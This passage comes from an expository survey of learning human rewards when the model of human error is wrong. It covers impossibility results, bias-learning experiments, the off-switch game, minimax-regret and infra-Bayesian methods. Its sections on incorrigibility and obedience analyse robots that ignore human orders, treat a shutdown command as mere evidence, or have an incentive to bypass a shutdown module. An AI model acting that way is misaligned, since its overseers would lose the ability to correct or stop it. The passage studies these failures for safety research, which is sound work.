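When many hypotheses fit the data, learners usually prefer the simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of x. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line loop prints them, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly needs a program about as long as the record. A prior based on this measure gives a hypothesis a weight of about 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight.

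Given any pair that explains the policy, a few lines of code produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. So for every pair (p, R) that fits,

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c₁ ≤ K(p, R) + c₁ + c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the lengths of those extra lines. No explanation of the commuter's behaviour, including the true one, can be much simpler than the degenerate ones. The result depends on the programming language, since a language could have a one-symbol name for the true pair, and Armstrong and Mindermann restrict it to languages in which the basic operations are short.

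This limits how much simpler the true pair can be than a degenerate one, but it does not prove that the true pair is more complex. If the true pair were the shortest program for her behaviour, and the extra lines came to 30 bits, the prior could still favour the true pair over a degenerate one by a billion to one. Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that Occam's razor fails also depends on their conjecture that any pair people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones.

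They give three arguments for this claim. First, a reasonable pair has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree about what is rational, across cultures and even with their own earlier answers, so choosing a decomposition adds information that the behaviour does not contain. Third, people have thought about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure for making the choice.

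The arguments make it plausible that a reasonable planner-reward pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the policy. The pair's extra information does not prove that it is more complex. For example, a short program that computes the first million digits of pi also determines all the later digits, yet it is probably still the shortest description of the first million. Human behaviour might or might not have a similarly compact source that divides into a planner and a reward.

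The last row of the table does not depend on a conjecture. Two minus signs, which take a few bits to write, turn the true pair into one with the opposite reward. Which version is shorter may depend on convention, since an engineer whose planners minimise a loss would record dinner as −4 and mean the same thing. The learner cannot tell from the commuter's behaviour which convention applies.

Other measures of simplicity do not help much. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting running time as well as length does not solve the problem. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, fails because every degenerate pair has either a trivial planner or a trivial reward. Requiring the planner and reward to be equally complex excludes the three standard degenerate pairs, but it probably still allows mixtures that use one of them in some states and another in other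 states.

### Why better predictions are not enough

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a less formal version of the argument in 2015. He imagines a program that has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and that only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem and considers it wide open.

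The lookup table already includes the person's answers to every question, so asking her adds nothing to it. Taking her answers at face value would still require an assumption about how what she wants leads to what she says.

Christiano argues that the difficulty arises because machine learning judges a model by how accurately it predicts. A perfectly accurate model of the hyperbolic commuter predicts that she will buy bread every evening. To do better than she does, a program has to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and predictive accuracy does not distinguish them. He therefore calls the error model "the main affair". A simple one may be good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He doubts that cognitive science will supply a better one, and thinks it is more likely to show that the question was not well defined.

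A model with the wrong reward can even predict behaviour better than one with the right reward. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts her correctly on 99% of days. A model with the right goal can predict fewer days correctly if it is slightly wrong about how she plans.

### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

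People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these assumptions normative because no amount of observed behaviour can establish them, and compare this to David Hume's argument that "ought" does not follow from "is". Their impossibility result applies to a learner without such assumptions. They hope that a few will be enough for a learner to infer the rest from data.

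*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), shows that the two fields make different normative assumptions about the same formula. In the econometric models it covers, people always take the best option, but the value of each option includes a part that only they can see and that varies from one occasion to the next. With the usual distribution for this hidden part, the choice probabilities have the same exponential form as in the Boltzmann-rational model. Suppose a commuter walks on to the restaurant 67% of the time and buys bread otherwise. Both models fit her choices equally well. If she is Boltzmann-rational, each evening with bread is a mistake that loses her 0.7 in reward. On the econometric reading, she had some reason to want bread more on those evenings, and a program that steered her to the restaurant would make her worse off.

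Evidence about how a person's brain reaches a decision might help to identify her reward. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a poker player with a strong hand calls instead of folding. She may want her opponent's money, in which case she estimates her chance of winning from her cards and calls because it is above a half. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, in which case she estimates that chance from his confident play and calls because it is below a half. An observer who could read her decision procedure could tell which she wants, provided that the observer also knew what its variables stood for. Working that out for a human brain is a hard problem in itself.

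### Learning biases from simulated people

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well some normative assumptions work in practice. They assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in all similar tasks. This assumption alone is not enough to identify the reward, because a planner that minimises the negated reward is just as consistent. One of their methods also uses tasks in which the learner knows the demonstrator's reward, and the other also assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

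The tasks were random 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Six of the twelve simulated demonstrators were an optimal one, a naïve hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, one who looked only a short way ahead, and two who misjudged where their moves would take them, one overconfident and the other underconfident. The other six were noisy versions of these. The learner represented the planner with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the repeated updates an exact planner uses to compute values. Training adjusts the network until it outputs the demonstrator's policies. The learner can then hold the network fixed and adjust a reward until the network outputs the observed policy.

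The first method trained the network on 7,000 policies with known rewards and then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. The second trained it to imitate a simulated optimal agent, and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies from the biased demonstrator. To score a method, Shah and colleagues planned optimally with the inferred reward and measured the true reward this earned, as a percentage of the maximum. Averaged over demonstrators, their results are:

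| Planner used by the learner | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network trained with the rewards, from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network trained with the rewards, from an arbitrary start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
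| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 96% | 48% | 72% |

On average, learning the bias did better than either fixed assumption. Shah and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the loss from using a neural network as the planner is much larger than this benefit. With an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner earned 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the first method and 88.5% for the second. (Their text gives 86.2% for the second, but in their table that figure belongs to a variant that trains the planner and the rewards in turn.) Their conclusion fits the demonstrators without noise, but across all twelve demonstrators the exact planner did worse than both learned ones, because noise greatly reduced its performance.

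The mazes were also an easy test, because a program that identifies the best square can go there and stay without having to account for most of a demonstrator's detours.

The results from the arbitrary start confirm the theoretical worry. From this start, the program made the best predictions, getting 72% of an optimal demonstrator's actions right after the walls had moved, compared with 64% from a near-optimal start. Yet the inferred reward was almost useless, scoring the same 2.6% for every demonstrator. This suggests that the inferred rewards did not depend on which demonstrator the program learned from, much as in the explanation that the commuter has no preferences.

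Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different tasks. For the foreseeable future, they recommend a middle ground between learning biases freely and building in known ones.

### Later attempts

Some later work takes this middle ground by learning within a structured model of human thought. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues) models people as planners who search for a while, act and then plan again, so it can infer a person's goal even from a failed attempt. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) infers biases in what a person pays attention to. The method was tested in real driving scenarios, but the drivers were trained programs rather than people.

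*Supervised Reward Inference* drops the planner and trains a network on tasks with known rewards to predict rewards directly from behaviour. In the mazes of Shah and colleagues, 5,000 examples were enough for nearly perfect scores with every type of demonstrator. Much of the loss in the earlier experiment therefore seems to have come from learning a planner and working backwards through it, not from the demonstrators' biases.

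The method also works when the demonstrator is not attempting the task. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrations showed only an arm reaching towards the goal. Policies trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for policies trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress.

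This took 1,280 training tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. In another version of the task, where demonstrators circled the wrong spot, the figure was 78% with that much data and 2% with 80 tasks and 100 labels each. The inferred reward was sometimes hackable when the labels did not cover the states a policy might explore.

The paper proves that, with enough data, the method does as well as the demonstrations allow. The proof assumes that the class of networks contains the right answer and that behaviour in use comes from the same distribution as in training, so the realizability assumption now applies to the network and the data instead of the human model. The labels replace the other normative assumptions. A simulator can supply the labels, but to label the commuter's behaviour, someone would have to know what she wanted on many earlier occasions, or give her tasks and hope that she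 has the same biases when she pursues her own goals.

Even when people's rewards are known, their beliefs remain unknown. Rawat and Rust report that preferences and beliefs cannot both be identified without restrictions, though knowing the reward helps. In tennis, for instance, servers can be assumed to want to win, so their serves help reveal their beliefs.

An observer who knows an agent's rewards may still be unable to predict what it will do outside the environment where it was observed, as Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the observer sees the agent's rewards and that the agent acts optimally on its beliefs, which are correct about the effects of its actions in the observed environment. In their example, a medical program chooses between two treatments. Two sets of beliefs fit everything observed so far but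 differ on patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Under one set, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of these patients and the second for 80%. Under the other, the figures are 80% and 40%, so the observer cannot predict which treatment the program will choose for them.

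## Methods meant to work without realizability

Since nobody can list all the ways people err, some researchers design programs to perform acceptably even when their model of people is wrong. Each of their methods drops one part of the realizability assumption but keeps another. One method keeps the program uncertain about its objective so that it defers to people. Other methods evaluate the program against the best hypothesis it has, guard against poor performance under any reward function that fits the data, or replace exact hypotheses with looser ones that are easier to satisfy.

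### Deferring to people

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot has a reason to leave its off switch working. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot maximises the human's expected utility, but only the human knows U.

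Suppose a program can book the commuter a table. It believes that the booking is worth 3 to her with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4, because she may have other plans. Booking without asking is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1. If the program asks and she always answers correctly, it books only when she wants the table, which is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Asking therefore gains 0.8. With a human who never errs, the general formula for this gain is

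Δ = min( E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)] ),

which is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could have either sign.

Mistakes weaken the case for asking. If the commuter lets the program go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)), asking is worth 1.62 when β = 1 but only 0.84 when β = 0.2, and then the program books without asking. Confidence has the same effect. With β = 1, the program stops asking once it puts the chance that she has other plans below about 7.5%. For a robot whose belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that

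Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction),

where π(U) is the probability that the human lets the robot act, π′ is its slope, and a correction is a decision by the human that differs from the robot's own best guess. A robot that is certain of U defers only to a human who never errs. That can be right: they give the example of a car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Nor can designers simply add uncertainty, because a robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants makes worse choices, and in their simulations the loss was greater when the robot had more options.

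These results assume that the robot's belief matches the true distribution of U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave misspecification to future work. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the human send the robot information about her preferences, but still assumes that both know the same correct prior, which it describes as unlikely in practice. If the booking program wrongly puts the chance of other plans at 1%, it books without asking. Whenever she does have plans, she loses 2 and has no chance to stop the booking.

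*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a human's orders cannot correct a robot whose reward was misprogrammed. A parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. One action is worth 2 − 52θ to her and another is always worth 1, so the first is slightly better if θ is 0 and much worse if θ is 1. The robot learns about θ from her orders. There is a 10% chance that its programmers made a sign error, so that it values the first action at 2 + 52θ. A robot with this error expects at least 2 from the first action for either value of θ, so it takes that action whatever she orders. In 5% of games the error coincides with θ = 1 and she gets −50. Even with the best possible orders, her average result is −1.05. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the robot treats it as more evidence about θ.

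The faulty robot is uncertain about its objective, but not about the part that is wrong. Carey notes that an incorrect prior can do the same damage as a sign error. Suppose the reward is correct and the robot expects 1% of orders to be random. An order to take the second action then multiplies the odds of θ = 1 by 199. The robot obeys only if the resulting probability of θ = 1 exceeds 1/52, so it ignores the order if its prior probability was below about 1 in 10,000. Repeated orders could overcome a prior that low unless it was zero.

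Carey's alternative is to make the robot obey shutdown commands regardless of its beliefs. The human can then order the second action and shut down any robot that takes the first, for an average of 0.9. This works only if the robot cannot avoid the states in which the command applies, because a faulty robot that can avoid them will. Compensating the robot for the reward it loses by shutting down is fragile, since even the smallest benefit from avoiding the button would lead the robot to avoid it. Carey would prefer safety to depend on a small module that engineers can verify, rather than on an entire prior and reward function, but leaves open how to remove the robot's incentive to bypass the module.

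### Missing features and obedience

In the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty is given. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that learns from orders. In each round, the human orders an action, and the robot estimates her reward weights from all the orders so far and takes the best action under that estimate. If the robot's model is correct and the human sometimes errs, the optimal robot gets more reward on average than one that always obeys. It gets the extra reward by disobeying, and in the long run it follows only the optimal orders.

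A robot whose model is missing a feature may disobey good orders. Suppose the commuter can choose between routes that take 10, 15 and 20 minutes, and orders the 15-minute one because it is the quietest. If the robot's only feature is time, no weight on time makes the middle route strictly better than both others. A robot that prefers either shorter or longer routes will therefore disobey, however often she repeats the order. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features obeyed less than they would have with the correct model, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more, and still reached the full advantage eventually because the larger class included the correct model. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

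A wrong β is again harmless for a robot that uses maximum likelihood, because it only rescales the estimate. It can harm the Bayesian robot, which is optimal when the model is correct, because β determines how much weight that robot gives to the orders relative to its prior.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should obey nearly any order that is the first it has received. The robot therefore obeys every order during a trial period and checks what share of them it would have followed had each been the first. If the share is low, it keeps obeying permanently. With a trial of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when no features were missing. Carey replies with a case that such tests miss. Suppose a robot's model merges two actions into one, and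 the human always chooses the better of the two. The robot predicts her choices perfectly and passes the test, but then performs the worse action.

### Agnostic guarantees

Learning theorists call a guarantee agnostic if it holds whether or not the truth is in the class. Take a finite class H, a loss between 0 and 1, and n independent observations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the hypothesis ĥ that fits the data best satisfies

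loss(ĥ) ≤ min over h in H of loss(h) + √( 2 log(2|H|/δ) / n ).

For 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 observations and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.046. More data shrink it towards zero but do not change the first term, the loss of the best hypothesis in the class.

In reward learning, an agnostic guarantee bounds only the loss in predicting behaviour. A learner that does not model the commuter's false belief about free tables infers 1.33 for dinner instead of 4, yet satisfies the guarantee with no remaining loss. Similarly, the linear reward that contradicts a unanimous preference of the voters has the lowest Bradley–Terry loss in its class. A useful agnostic guarantee would have to bound the loss in true return, which the data do not include.

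Agnostic guarantees are more useful when the learner can observe the thing it is modelling, as with simulators. Dann and colleagues consider a game of T rounds in which an adversary picks a policy and the learner picks a simulator from a fixed class. The average gap between real and simulated returns is at most

γ Rmax / (1 − γ)^(3/2) × √( ½ ( D_best + Regret/T ) ).

Rmax is the largest reward. D_best is the average KL divergence from reality of the best single simulator in the class, added up over each policy's discounted visits. Regret is the learner's total log loss minus that simulator's. Learning can drive the regret term to zero, but not the D_best term. If rewards are at most 1, γ = 0.9, and the best simulator has a divergence of 0.001 per step, a gap of up to 2.0 may remain, out of a highest possible return of 10.

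Some regret bounds for reinforcement learning have a similar term, which grows each round by a fixed amount proportional to the distance between the environment and the class. Appel and Kosoy (2025) object in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that such bounds typically require a model that is approximately right in every state, whereas realistic models are often inaccurate outside particular regions.

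Bayesian learners do not always have an agnostic guarantee, even for prediction. In a finite class, the total log loss of a Bayesian mixture exceeds that of any hypothesis by at most log(1/p), where p is the hypothesis's prior probability, so the excess per observation shrinks to zero. But *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) cites a proof that for one infinite class, every Bayesian predictor can fall behind the best hypothesis at a constant rate, although a non-Bayesian predictor does not.

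### Doing acceptably under every reward that fits

Instead of settling on one reward function, a learner can keep the whole set F of reward functions that fit the data, known as the feasible set. It can then look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret:

min over π of max over R in F of [ max J_R − J_R(π) ],

where J_R is expected return under R.

Suppose the commuter always walks on when the chance of a table is 3/4. A learner that assumes she is optimal infers that bread is worth at most 0.675 times as much as dinner. It also assumes that each is worth between 0 and 4. The learner then has to choose for her on an evening when the chance of a table is 1/2. Always walking on could give a regret of up to 0.9, and always buying bread could give up to 1.8. Walking on with probability 2/3 limits the regret to 0.6 under every reward function that fits the learner's assumptions. If her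 true values are 4 for dinner and 2 for bread, the regret is 0.13.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) compares this approach with two others. Many methods pick one reward function from the set, with no guarantee that it is the right one. Others minimise average regret, which amounts to planning with the mean reward. If all the rewards in the commuter's set are equally likely, the means are 2.67 for dinner and 0.9 for bread, so the program always walks on.

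Lazzati and Metelli object that the worst-case approach can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. It also needs limits on the rewards, since without them every policy has infinite worst-case regret, and the limits affect the answer. If the learner caps the reward for bread at 1 instead of 4, it walks on with probability 0.84, and the commuter's true reward is no longer in the set. Averaging over bounded rewards with a uniform prior is biased towards policies that are optimal for more of those rewards. Lazzati and Metelli construct priors that treat all policies alike and derive formulas for the resulting means.

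The limit of 0.6 holds only if the true reward is in F, which requires a correct model of the human. For example, a learner that assumes the hyperbolic commuter is optimal excludes her true reward from F.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the assumption of optimality. They attach to each demonstrator k a limit εₖ on that person's regret, and keep every reward function with

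max J_R − J_R(πₖ) ≤ εₖ for every k.

The demonstrators may err in any way within these limits. Shrinking a reward function shrinks every regret, so Kim and colleagues fix the scale by requiring rewards to be non-negative and sum to one.

On the commuter's own scale, a limit of 0.7 is just enough to include her true reward, but with that limit her behaviour alone supports little improvement. If the learner again lets bread and dinner be worth anything from 0 to 4, the safest policy buys bread 85% of the time and still has a worst-case regret of 0.6. If the learner also has data from someone with the same tastes who always walks on, with a limit of 0.1, the safest policy walks on 87.5% of the time and its worst-case regret falls to 0.09.

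Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of candidate reward functions, and that the set can become accurate even when no demonstrator is close to optimal. For this to happen, the demonstrators must together rule out every reward function under which the truly optimal behaviour would do badly, and their limits must be nearly tight. In a test on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The regret of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. With a maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

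A constant reward function would get a perfect score on this measure. To avoid such functions, Kim and colleagues select the reward function in the set that best separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline policy. The program then goes back to optimising a single reward function, without the worst-case protection.

The method still assumes that the limits are correct. With a limit of 0.5 instead of 0.7, the set would exclude the hyperbolic commuter's true reward. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning the limits when they are unknown. But people's behaviour alone cannot establish a limit on their regret, because the limit describes how well they do by their own standards.

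### When the true reward is not enough

For imitation, a reward class can be insufficient even if it contains only the true reward. This problem does not arise when each task is a single decision. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes a result by Joshi and colleagues for this case. If the true reward is one of |R| candidates, a learner that sees m correct answers can get within roughly log|R|/m of the best possible performance.

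Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, prove that this can fail with only two steps. They construct a family of environments with about X states, all with the same reward function, and give the learner that function as its only hypothesis. The learner does not know the transition function or observe rewards, but it can act in the environment and ask an optimal expert what to do in each state it reaches. In the worst case, any such learner needs a number of rounds proportional to X/ε to come within ε of the expert.

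The reward function identifies the good destinations but not the actions that lead to them. Suppose that on 4% of days the commuter starts from one of 1,000 unfamiliar junctions, where one of two streets leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing. Even a program given this information must guess at any junction it has not seen. Its average loss falls to 0.01 only after it has seen half of the junctions, which takes about 17,000 days.

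The lower bound applies even when the learner can query the expert along its own path, so poor coverage in the demonstrations does not fully explain it. The bound depends on the dynamics being unknown, because a learner that knew the transition function could compute an optimal policy directly from the reward. Most theorems on misspecified human models assume a known transition function, so the new result does not contradict them.

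Viano and colleagues also consider a class that contains the expert's value function, meaning the expected return from each action if the expert then takes over. This function contains information about where actions lead. The table shows when a learner can match the expert using an amount of data that depends on the size of the class but not on the number of states.

| What the class is sure to contain | From recorded demonstrations alone | If the expert also answers questions on the learner's path |
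|---|---|---|
| The true reward function | No | No |
| The expert's value function | No | Yes |
| The expert's policy | Yes | Yes |

Coverage explains the difference in the middle row. Recorded demonstrations contain only the states that the expert visits, and a learner that matches the expert's values without copying every action can reach states missing from the recordings. With recorded data alone, the lower bound of X/ε holds even for a class of two value functions. A learner that can query the expert avoids this problem, but its guarantee still requires realizability, in this case of the value function.

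### Infra-Bayesianism

When the environment is too complex to describe exactly, a learner can describe it loosely. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, proposed a framework meant to solve nonrealizability in this way. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over what will happen after each action, where an ordinary hypothesis gives only one. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis is true if the real distribution is always in the set. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that can predict objects with ordinary probabilities but can only narrow down people's behaviour to a set.

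The agent values each action by its lowest expected value under any distribution in the set, and picks the action for which this is highest. Suppose a program is given that bread is worth 2 to the commuter and dinner is worth 4, and that the chance of a table each evening is between 0.6 and 0.9. The chance may vary in any way within that range, even in response to the program's earlier actions. Walking on is worth at least 0.9 × 0.6 × 4 = 2.16, which is more than bread, so the program walks on. If the range were 0.4 to 0.9, this lower bound would be 1.44, and the program would buy bread.

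For a hypothesis M that assigns the set M(a) to action a, Appel and Kosoy define regret over T rounds as

T × max over a of [ min over μ in M(a) of E_μ(reward) ] − E[ total reward received ],

for the environment within M that makes it largest. The benchmark is the return that M guarantees, not the best return possible in hindsight. They prove upper bounds on this regret for robust versions of two standard problems. In one of them the agent plays T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, and regret grows as H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per episode therefore goes to zero. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

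A loose hypothesis is easy to satisfy but guarantees little. If the program allows for any chance between 0.4 and 0.9 and the real chance is always 0.9, buying bread costs the commuter 1.24 every evening yet counts as zero regret. The program does better if its class also includes the hypothesis that the chance is between 0.8 and 0.9. If it has low regret for every hypothesis in the class, it earns about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees, which here is 2.88.

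In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026) built a small working agent for problems without states. The agent stores each distribution μ with a weight λ and an offset b, and values a plan with return f at λE_μ[f] + b under μ. After an observation, it keeps only the part of μ that is still possible, and adds to b the return it would have expected in the excluded cases. Without this offset, the worst case might change after the observation and lead the agent to abandon a plan that was best beforehand.

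In their main test, each agent chose repeatedly between two arms, which paid 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 respectively. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agent started with a prior probability that the world was risky, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent assumed the worse case for each action.

| Worlds that were really risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
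|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

In safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution brought its regret close to the maximum of 40, which an agent would reach by always choosing the worse arm. The experiment also does not test nonrealizability, because the Bayesian agent's hypotheses included risky worlds, although its prior gave them too little weight.

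In a second test, the probability of a reward could change arbitrarily at each step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for one arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other, so no fixed probability describes the environment. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, and would have done so even if the first arm had kept giving more reward. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed probabilities would make the same choice, and that their agent's regret still grows linearly. They measure regret against the best policy for the true world, a harder standard than the guaranteed value that Appel and Kosoy use.

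Appel and Kosoy also assume that the agent can calculate its reward from its action and what it observes. A reward learner cannot do this, because it observes the commuter's choices and must infer from them what dinner is worth to her. It could use a set-valued model of the commuter, such as one that allows any behaviour with a regret of at most 0.7. But this is the constraint Kim and colleagues use, and someone would still have to know that a bound of 0.7 is high enough to cover her actual behaviour.

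## Experiments in which the true reward is known

Measuring the error in a learned reward function requires knowing the true one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, point out that asking people for it does not help, because interpreting their answers requires a model of human behavior, which is what the experiment is meant to test. Researchers also cannot give a volunteer one bias and remove all the others. They therefore choose a reward function, program a simulated person who pursues it imperfectly, and compare the reward function a learner infers with the one they chose.

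With this design, researchers can measure exactly how much damage a chosen bias does in a chosen environment, but not the effects of biases they did not program. They also do not search for the worst case. The negative theorems depend on particular pairs of reward functions, and an average over random environments may never include such a pair.

### Biased people can be easier to read

An exact planner computes the value of a state by adding the best action's expected reward to the discounted value of the next state, and repeats this until the values settle. Chan and colleagues produced biases by changing one part of this calculation at a time. Distorting the transition probabilities makes the planner optimistic, or makes it misjudge its control over events. Lowering the discount factor or repeating the calculation fewer times makes it short-sighted. Other changes produce planners that choose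 noisily, discount hyperbolically, weigh losses more heavily than gains, or care only about the best moment of an experience.

The main test used 20 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions. Three rewards were unknown, each with four possible values, giving 64 possible reward functions. The learner watched 3, 15 or 30 steps and applied Bayes' rule exactly. Chan and colleagues scored it by log loss, the negative log of its final probability for the true reward function, so lower is better. A learner that always treats all 64 as equally likely scores log 64, or 4.16.

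When the learner knew the bias and its strength, biased people were often more informative than rational ones. For every bias except the distorted perception of gains and losses, at least one strength gave a lower loss than perfect rationality after 30 steps. A strong optimist gave the lowest loss, followed by someone who treats the possible outcomes of an action as almost equally likely, and then a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10. The comparison somewhat favors the biases, because Chan and colleagues picked the best strength of each.

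The theory implies that noisy choices reveal more than optimal ones. The experiments show that consistent mistakes can also reveal more. In a driving simulator, a driver had to merge into a lane, and the learner had to infer which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed. The driver planned only a few steps ahead, and the learner knew how many.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Similarity of estimated and true weights | Return from planning with the estimate |
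|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Guessing among four weights gives a loss of 1.386, so the behaviour of the driver who plans seven steps ahead reveals practically nothing about the weight. This driver merges in much the same way whatever the weight is. The more short-sighted drivers leave the road to overtake if they care enough about speed. The expected loss is 0.69 if their behaviour divides the four weights into two pairs, and 0.82 if it separates one weight from the other three. The last two columns come from a different inference method, which started its search at the true weights, so its results are probably better than a real learner could achieve.

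The advantage disappears when the learner doesn't know about the bias. Chan and colleagues had the learner treat every biased person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. This increased the loss by far more than the loss differed between any two biases, and sometimes the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour.

The hyperbolic commuter shows how this can happen. Suppose the learner is given that bread is worth 2 to her, and starts with equal probabilities that dinner is worth 4, the true value, or 2. With β = 10, it predicts that she will buy bread 0.09% of the time if dinner is worth 4 and 99.8% of the time if dinner is worth 2. After observing her buy bread on one evening, it assigns the true value a probability of about 0.0009, and its log loss rises from 0.69 to 7.0.

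The guarantee from the theorem on Boltzmann-rational learners does not hold here, because someone with a consistent bias and no noise takes the same wrong action every time.

However, a rough idea of the bias was often enough. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias with the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did a learner that modelled a limited planning horizon as a low discount factor, or vice versa.

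### Options the person never had

People can also look biased because they had fewer options than the learner thinks. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging caught her eye. A robot that assumes she also saw a cheaper, larger packet concludes that she likes bright packaging and paying more.

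They tested such errors in four 20-by-20 grids. Reaching a goal square gave a reward of 2, and the robot had to learn the person's penalties for lava and for each extra step. The simulated person demonstrated the best path in her own set of options, and the robot treated it as a Boltzmann-rational choice from the set it assumed. Regret here is the return lost compared with a robot that knows the right set, so it can be negative if the wrong assumption helps.

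| Did the person have the best option? | Options the robot assumes | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of hers | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Yes | All of hers and more | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| Yes | Some of hers and some others | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| No | All of hers and more | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| No | Some of hers and some others | 2.06 | 6.38 |

The median regret was zero in every row, because the error usually changed the robot's beliefs too little to change its path. The mean in the last row is large because of a few cases with very high regret. The worst had a regret of 24.7, which accounts for about half of the mean over 24 cases.

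In those disasters, the person's choice was the worst option in the robot's assumed set. In one example, she had only two paths, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot did not know about the other bad path but assumed she could have taken several shorter and safer ones. It concluded that she wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible. This cannot happen if the assumed set includes everything she could really do, because it then contains the options she rejected. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many options rather than too few.

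The regrets in the first two rows are equal and opposite because the rows swap the set the person has with the set the robot assumes. Suppose she would make the same choice from set X as from set Y. If she has X and the robot assumes Y, the regret is the return from reasoning with X minus the return from reasoning with Y. Swapping the sets reverses the sign, so the average regret is zero if both arrangements are equally likely. The proof does not cover cases where the missing options would have changed her choice, including those in the last two rows.

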